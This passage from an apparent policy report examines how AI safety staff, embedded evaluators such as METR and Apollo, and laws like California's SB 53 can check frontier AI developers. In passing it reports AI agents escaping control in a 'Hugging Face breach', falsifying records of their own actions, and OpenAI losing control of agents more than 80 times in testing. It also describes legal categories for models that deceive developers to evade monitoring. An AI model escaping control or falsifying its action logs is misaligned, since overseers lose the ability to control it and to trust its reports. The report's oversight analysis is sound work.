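The Next Web pointed out that the new arrangement may help specialists notice problems sooner because they work beside the engineers, and that managers can ignore warnings from a central unit. But specialists in separate groups may find it harder to see how risks combine, and they may depend on the goodwill of colleagues whose models they assess. Government economists told Shapiro and Stanley about a similar trade-off. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because of its hacking ability, so the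 assessments still had some effect, although the company did not say who made the decision.

The reorganisation also coincided with heavy turnover. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and the chief futurist, as well as Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. However good the new leaders may be, staff who had spent months persuading the old ones had to start again.

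In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later it dissolved the team, and it did not need anyone's permission to do so. A public agency that broke up its environmental staff would still have to produce impact statements, so it would soon need to hire or borrow people to write them.

### Anthropic's trust and safety policy

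Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, set up the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets directors put this purpose ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue directors for failing to balance the two. The same law covers OpenAI, where a 2 percent stake would be worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in August 2026.

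If a company is listed on a stock exchange, holding $2 million of its shares is enough to sue. Once Anthropic is listed, some of its safety researchers may be able to sue on their own, as shareholders rather than employees. They would probably lose, because the law protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could have approved.

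Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed that share of the board to grow to a majority. Trustees can choose directors who will listen to safety staff, but they do not decide on releases. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

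Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has more effect on the staff's daily work. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that executive. Staff can use such a channel even if the company has broken no law, a situation many whistleblower statutes would not cover. But if Anthropic punished an employee for using it, the employee would need another legal claim, perhaps that the promise had become part of the employment contract.

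In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of the policy's most important promises, an unconditional commitment in earlier versions to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. That may be right, but a safety researcher could no longer hold managers to the old promise, and Anthropic did not need a legislature's vote to change it.

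The table compares these documents. It leaves out laws such as SB 53, which can attach penalties to some company policies.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can enforce it in court | What an employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | OpenAI | Nobody directly, though attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's legal purpose | Cite it to managers |
| OpenAI's 2025 conditions | OpenAI, with the attorneys general | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Report a breach to them |
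| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Nobody under the policy itself | Raise concerns internally |
| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | The board and shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Sue only as such a shareholder |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A supermajority of shareholders, even if the trustees object | Anthropic and large, long-standing shareholders | Write to the trustees |
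| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the trust | Nobody under the policy itself | Report a breach internally |

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026). Embedded evaluators do much the same work as internal safety advocates, but another organisation employs them, so a manager at the developer can't give them a poor rating or threaten their shares.

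Resident evaluators can also examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach. Some dangers depend on how a company monitors its models, and an evaluator can't learn that by testing the model alone.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that their access was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working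 on the same risks. This may protect Anthropic's staff as well as help METR. Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. Anthropic decides whether a passage fits these categories, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms improve on those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR disclosed it.

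Some evaluators get less favorable terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models work. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters' sources said that until at least October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

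### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and then to test the company's monitoring again.
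- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

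Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research prototype behind the Hugging Face breach was one of these models, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public about a problem in it if it had found one.

It could have told the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee's access to the full report may be the most useful term for OpenAI's own safety staff, because the committee can halt a release and will be able to read a critical analysis that managers have not edited.

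Apollo agreed to publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but a company could also decline to confirm an accurate account that embarrasses it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

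*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agreed, but still welcomed the programme because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the use of resident bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The two groups do similar work but have very different powers.

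A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Federal law lets an examiner of a national bank investigate all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, and in serious cases remove its executives.

METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, whereas a bank examiner can insist on seeing a bank's figures. During its autumn assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

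Evaluators also have to consider whether companies will invite them back. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Transluce's and Apollo's pilots at OpenAI expire after a few weeks or months, so the company can end either relationship by not renewing the pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

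Examiners face stricter rules on conflicts of interest than evaluators do. Federal employees who are negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect its finances, and a bank's senior examiner generally cannot work for that bank within a year of leaving the government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company. But one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

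Evaluators have more freedom than bank examiners to publish their findings. Regulators keep examination results confidential, and a bank generally may not publish them either. The public usually learns what examiners thought only after a bank has failed. METR can publish criticism of a developer that is still in business, which gives customers, investors and legislators a chance to respond.

Statutory powers are also of little use if regulators hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

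Resident examiners can also come into conflict with their own managers. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit.

### METR's November reports on Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports that show what an evaluator inside a company can find. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice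 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The other report reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

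The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but it hid the company's uncertainty about whether it had already passed that level. Anthropic's staff could see the same discrepancy, but an employee who described the private version publicly would probably have breached a confidentiality agreement, whereas METR's contract allowed it to describe that version.

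METR had also challenged Anthropic's reasoning earlier. In its May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that part of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is closer to the bargaining that Taylor described, because an outside reviewer was about to publish a criticism and the company had a reason to improve its analysis. However, the example concerns a report's wording and evidence, and does not show that Anthropic changed a decision about a model.

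Readers had little way to check the November assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that this information could speed up other AI developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August. A year earlier, in a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2025) had judged the redactions justified on balance.

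Anthropic's concern about accelerating its competitors is reasonable, particularly since faster development was the danger that METR was studying. But the company also kept the information from people who could have read it privately. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons' business committee, wrote on November 27 to ask about the redactions, and Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. According to *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Judges in the grazing case, by contrast, could read what the agency's managers had deleted.

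### Promises that exceed the law, and who can withdraw them

Companies can promise more than legislators are likely to require. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model on safety grounds alone, whereas NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. Companies can also move faster. Anthropic gave METR's staff access within weeks of Amodei's proposal, while Congress might have spent years deciding who qualified as an evaluator.

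Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates, since some of them are friends and METR shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. The November reports weaken the claim that METR lacks independence, because METR criticised Anthropic in public. METR also does not depend on Anthropic for money. It took no payment for the assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

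The objection that companies can revoke their promises is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and METR's check on computing power, and OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team. Neither company broke a law that safety staff could have enforced. Companies are also most likely to withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when staff need it most.

Safety staff gain most from a company's promise when someone outside the company knows its terms and would object to its removal, because the promise is then harder to withdraw. OpenAI would have to deal with two attorneys general before it could weaken the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic could end METR's access, but METR could tell the public, and Anthropic would have to explain itself to customers and investors. Managers can rewrite a purely internal policy more quietly, or reassign the staff who apply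 it.

Governments could make evaluators' access more secure by paying for it and requiring developers to grant it. Anthropic aims to propose how they might do so by December 15, 2026, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back, and would be much more like the bank examiner in Anthropic's comparison.

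## California's frontier AI law and the laws modelled on it

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, gives safety staff somewhat firmer support. Since January 2026, the law has made several of AI developers' voluntary promises legal duties, and it gives some safety staff a right to report dangers. A developer still writes its own safety policy, but the state can now fine it for breaking that policy.

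### How SB 53 gives a safety finding legal weight

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these are companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which is narrowly defined. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

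Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for these risks, what it does about them, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. If the framework promises a biosecurity test before every release and managers skip one to meet a launch date, an evaluator's note about the skipped test is now evidence that the company has broken the law. Before 2026, the evaluator could complain only that the company had broken its own policy. Managers can still rewrite the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

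When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. An evaluator whose results don't match the summary may have found a violation. Unlike the FDA's summaries, though, the developer's need not mention staff who disagreed. The developer can also publish it when it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to comment beforehand.

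This report does not cover models that stay inside the company, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach. A large developer must send summaries of its risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, but an official who has one can compare it with what an employee reports.

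Developers must also report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

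The company has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A dated message from the employee who first noticed the problem can therefore establish when the reporting period began.

The Hugging Face breach may not have met any of these definitions, because nobody appears to have been hurt. The fourth comes closest, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. An employee who saw the alerts in June 2026 could not have been sure that the company had to report to the state.

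The ban on false statements may be the most useful duty for safety staff. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not make one about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If an evaluator has written a memo telling managers that a model gives real help with a pathogen, the managers will struggle to argue later that it was reasonable to tell the public otherwise. A manager who understands this has a reason to deal with the memo before publishing anything. Taylor described similar bargaining at public agencies, but a fishing club could often read the agency's file, while the attorney general would first have to obtain the developer's memo.

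### The staff provisions

Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, listed by FindLaw as in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports or using contracts to prevent those reports. For example, a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop a biosecurity evaluator from making such a report to the attorney general. Developers must also remind covered employees of their rights, for instance through an annual written notice.

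SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

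SB 53 protects reports of violations of the law itself. It also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This second protection is new in California, but its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is high. As LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and nobody can calculate the likely toll of an unfamiliar danger with much confidence. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would not qualify either, nor would a cyberattack that a person directed the model to carry out. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has no minimum number of casualties.

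Covered employees can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. A member of Congress might not count as a federal authority.

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Managers who overrule an evaluator therefore can't count on keeping the dispute from the board. But if only a few people can use the channel, the company may be able to guess who wrote a report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported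 concern could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this section if managers punished her.

In court, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to her punishment, and the developer must then justify the punishment. This burden of proof already applied to other whistleblowers in California. A judge with reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law can grant a temporary order, which might reinstate an evaluator while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may also recover her legal fees.

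California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to LawAI, while fines for other breaches of SB 53 can reach $1 million each. For a company that barely qualifies as large under the law, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of annual revenue. An employee's lawsuit is probably a greater deterrent, because she can claim damages.

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. It also doesn't protect outside evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic, or explicitly protect anyone who warns the public, even of imminent danger.

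### Three employees with the same concern

Suppose tests suggest that a developer's new model could help a novice make a pathogen capable of killing thousands of people. The company releases the model anyway. Its framework permits this, and its published report describes the results accurately, so it has not violated SB 53. Three employees object:

1. The biosecurity evaluator who ran the tests writes to the attorney general. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.
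2. An engineer who prepares training data has seen the results and sends the attorney general the same letter. He is probably not a covered employee, and California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protects only reports of suspected violations. He has no clear protection.
3. A second evaluator on the biosecurity team sends the results to a university biologist for an opinion. She is a covered employee, but the biologist is not a permitted recipient, so the company may lawfully dismiss her.

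If the company's report had instead claimed that the tests found no significant danger, that could be a false statement under SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect the engineer for reporting it to the attorney general. The second evaluator would still have no protection for writing to the biologist. Assessment duties can therefore extend protection beyond the safety team, because requiring a company to put more in writing gives its staff more that they can report as a violation.

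### Who can sue

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Employees can sue over retaliation, but not over the danger they reported. An evaluator who reports a danger might therefore keep her job but see nothing done about the model. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The public will learn little about such reports, because public records law does not cover them and the attorney general's yearly account, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous and aggregated information.

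Members of the public have no right to sue under SB 53. They may be able to sue indirectly under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims by people who have lost money or property because of an unlawful business practice. Courts have sometimes allowed such claims over breaches of statutes that private people could not enforce directly, but it is uncertain whether they would for SB 53. Because the plaintiff must already have lost money or property, such a claim would not help anyone trying to stop a release.

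People who have been harmed can bring ordinary injury claims, which can draw on what safety staff said. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that Sam Altman had overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Such a suit may make managers more careful about the next model, but it comes too late to affect the release of the model in question.

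### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not used them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

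The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own legal duties, since a company can write them ambiguously and then choose the easier reading. OpenAI relied partly on the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group, so a written dissent from a staff member on that group would have been important evidence. Outsiders had only the published documents. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

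On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

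Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Laws older than SB 53 may suit that aim better, because SB 53 provides for fines over a developer's safety failures but not for court orders to correct them, and its definition of a critical safety incident may not fit the breach. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

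Staff warnings could matter in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. If a judge applied similar reasoning to OpenAI, the two employees' emails about weak monitoring could be evidence that the company knew of a hazard.

The state has had trouble getting that kind of evidence. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office. If the allegation is right, even an official with subpoena power may need an employee to tell them which documents to ask for.

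Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of deceptive practices, including suppressing internal safety warnings. Both states have treated a company's handling of staff warnings as part of a case about misleading the public, and neither needed a special AI law to do so.

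### Whether 10^26 operations still captures the leading developers

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computation went into training a model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. In late January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. SB 53's main duties may therefore not have applied to Anthropic or Google, two of the three leading AI companies, when the law took effect.

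A fixed threshold is likely to miss more models over time, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. A company could then reach the frontier without having to give the state a framework or an incident report, and an evaluator there would have no right under SB 53 to report a danger.

The assessment duties apply only to models above the threshold, but the staff provisions also cover smaller ones. Once a company has trained a model above the threshold, its covered employees can report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, because the Labor Code section uses a broader definition.

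By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, though the legislature would still have to act. The EU's threshold starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can add models that used less computation case by case, based on their capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The EU's approach is less predictable for companies but less likely to leave out a leading one.

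### Disclosure without a safety standard

SB 53 requires developers to disclose and follow their own plans, but does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described this as a low floor, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation called for regulators to have the power to set minimum standards. The group preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

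The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a related argument in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that a law that produces evidence helps legislators decide what to do next, since acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

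The case for starting with disclosure is reasonable, but it depends on someone checking what companies disclose. Safety staff are best placed to notice a false claim, so the gaps in their protection weaken the whole scheme. The state also needs people who can understand what staff report. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

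California may add outside checks on AI developers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new state law, SB 813, that creates government-approved auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to make independent verification compulsory and whether to place auditors inside companies. The recommendations were due on November 16, the day Bonta sued OpenAI.

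### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the Act into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

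New York's RAISE Act has no staff protections like California's, but the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers many individual contractors and doesn't require the danger to threaten many lives. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be better protected than one doing the same job in San Francisco, although neither New York's law nor California's protects disclosures to the press.

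Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law has the same reporting deadline as New York's and gives covered employees an anonymous channel like California's. It also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An evaluator whose managers have dismissed her concern may find it easier to take it to an auditor who is already asking questions.

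### The EU's AI Act, code of practice and whistleblower directive

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks those models pose and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, the largest possible fine could be thousands of times California's maximum for a single violation.

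A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each covered model before releasing it in Europe. They must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also promise to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to punish workers who give the authorities information about serious risks.

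LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of the reporting duty legally uncertain. It gives the example of a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, which involved RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

People who report violations of the Act can also rely on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which is close to what the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter requested. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, not every serious danger, and it works through member states' national laws. An OpenAI evaluator employed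 in San Francisco may not be able to use it.

### Rival bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide, with no threshold for computing power or deaths. They could tell a supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress about a violation of federal law, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not force the case into private arbitration.

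The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026, would create federal duties similar to California's. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but its staff provisions are weaker than California's because they would not require an anonymous reporting channel. The draft would go further on audits by requiring a licensed auditor with access to unredacted documents to judge every six months whether a large developer was managing catastrophic risks adequately.

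| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine | Protected staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | Catastrophic dangers (safety staff only) and violations (all employees) |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Public dangers and violations, under the state's general law |
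| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Violations, including reports by contractors |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation per day | Violations of federal AI law |

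The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed another federal framework by October 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that any such federal law should override state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. That is a fair concern for a company facing different deadlines in several states, though the three state laws already share most of their definitions.

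The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft federal law to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. If courts decided that it also displaced SB 53's staff provisions, a biosecurity evaluator in San Francisco would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger when no law had been broken. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would restore that right and extend it to her colleagues outside the safety team.

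## Data protection officers and Boeing's delegated engineers: protected insiders in private companies

SB 53 protects some reports by safety staff, but it doesn't require an AI developer to employ anyone in that role or to consult them before a release. Laws in two other fields go further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to punish the officer for doing the job. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets more than a thousand Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf.

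### Impact assessments and the officer's advice

Article 37 of the GDPR requires a company to appoint a data protection officer if its core business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale or processing large amounts of sensitive information, such as health records. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor.

Suppose a chain of private clinics wants to use software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill. It would have to go through the following steps:

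1. Under Article 35, the company must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts, because the plan is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment describes the plan, explains why the company needs the data, and sets out the risks and safeguards.
2. The company must ask the officer for advice on the assessment. Article 39 also makes the officer responsible for monitoring how the company carries it out.
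3. Managers decide whether to take the advice. Guidelines from European regulators tell them to give written reasons in the assessment if they reject it.
4. Under Article 36, the company must consult the national data protection regulator before going ahead if its safeguards would still leave a high risk. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, may take another six, and can forbid the plan.

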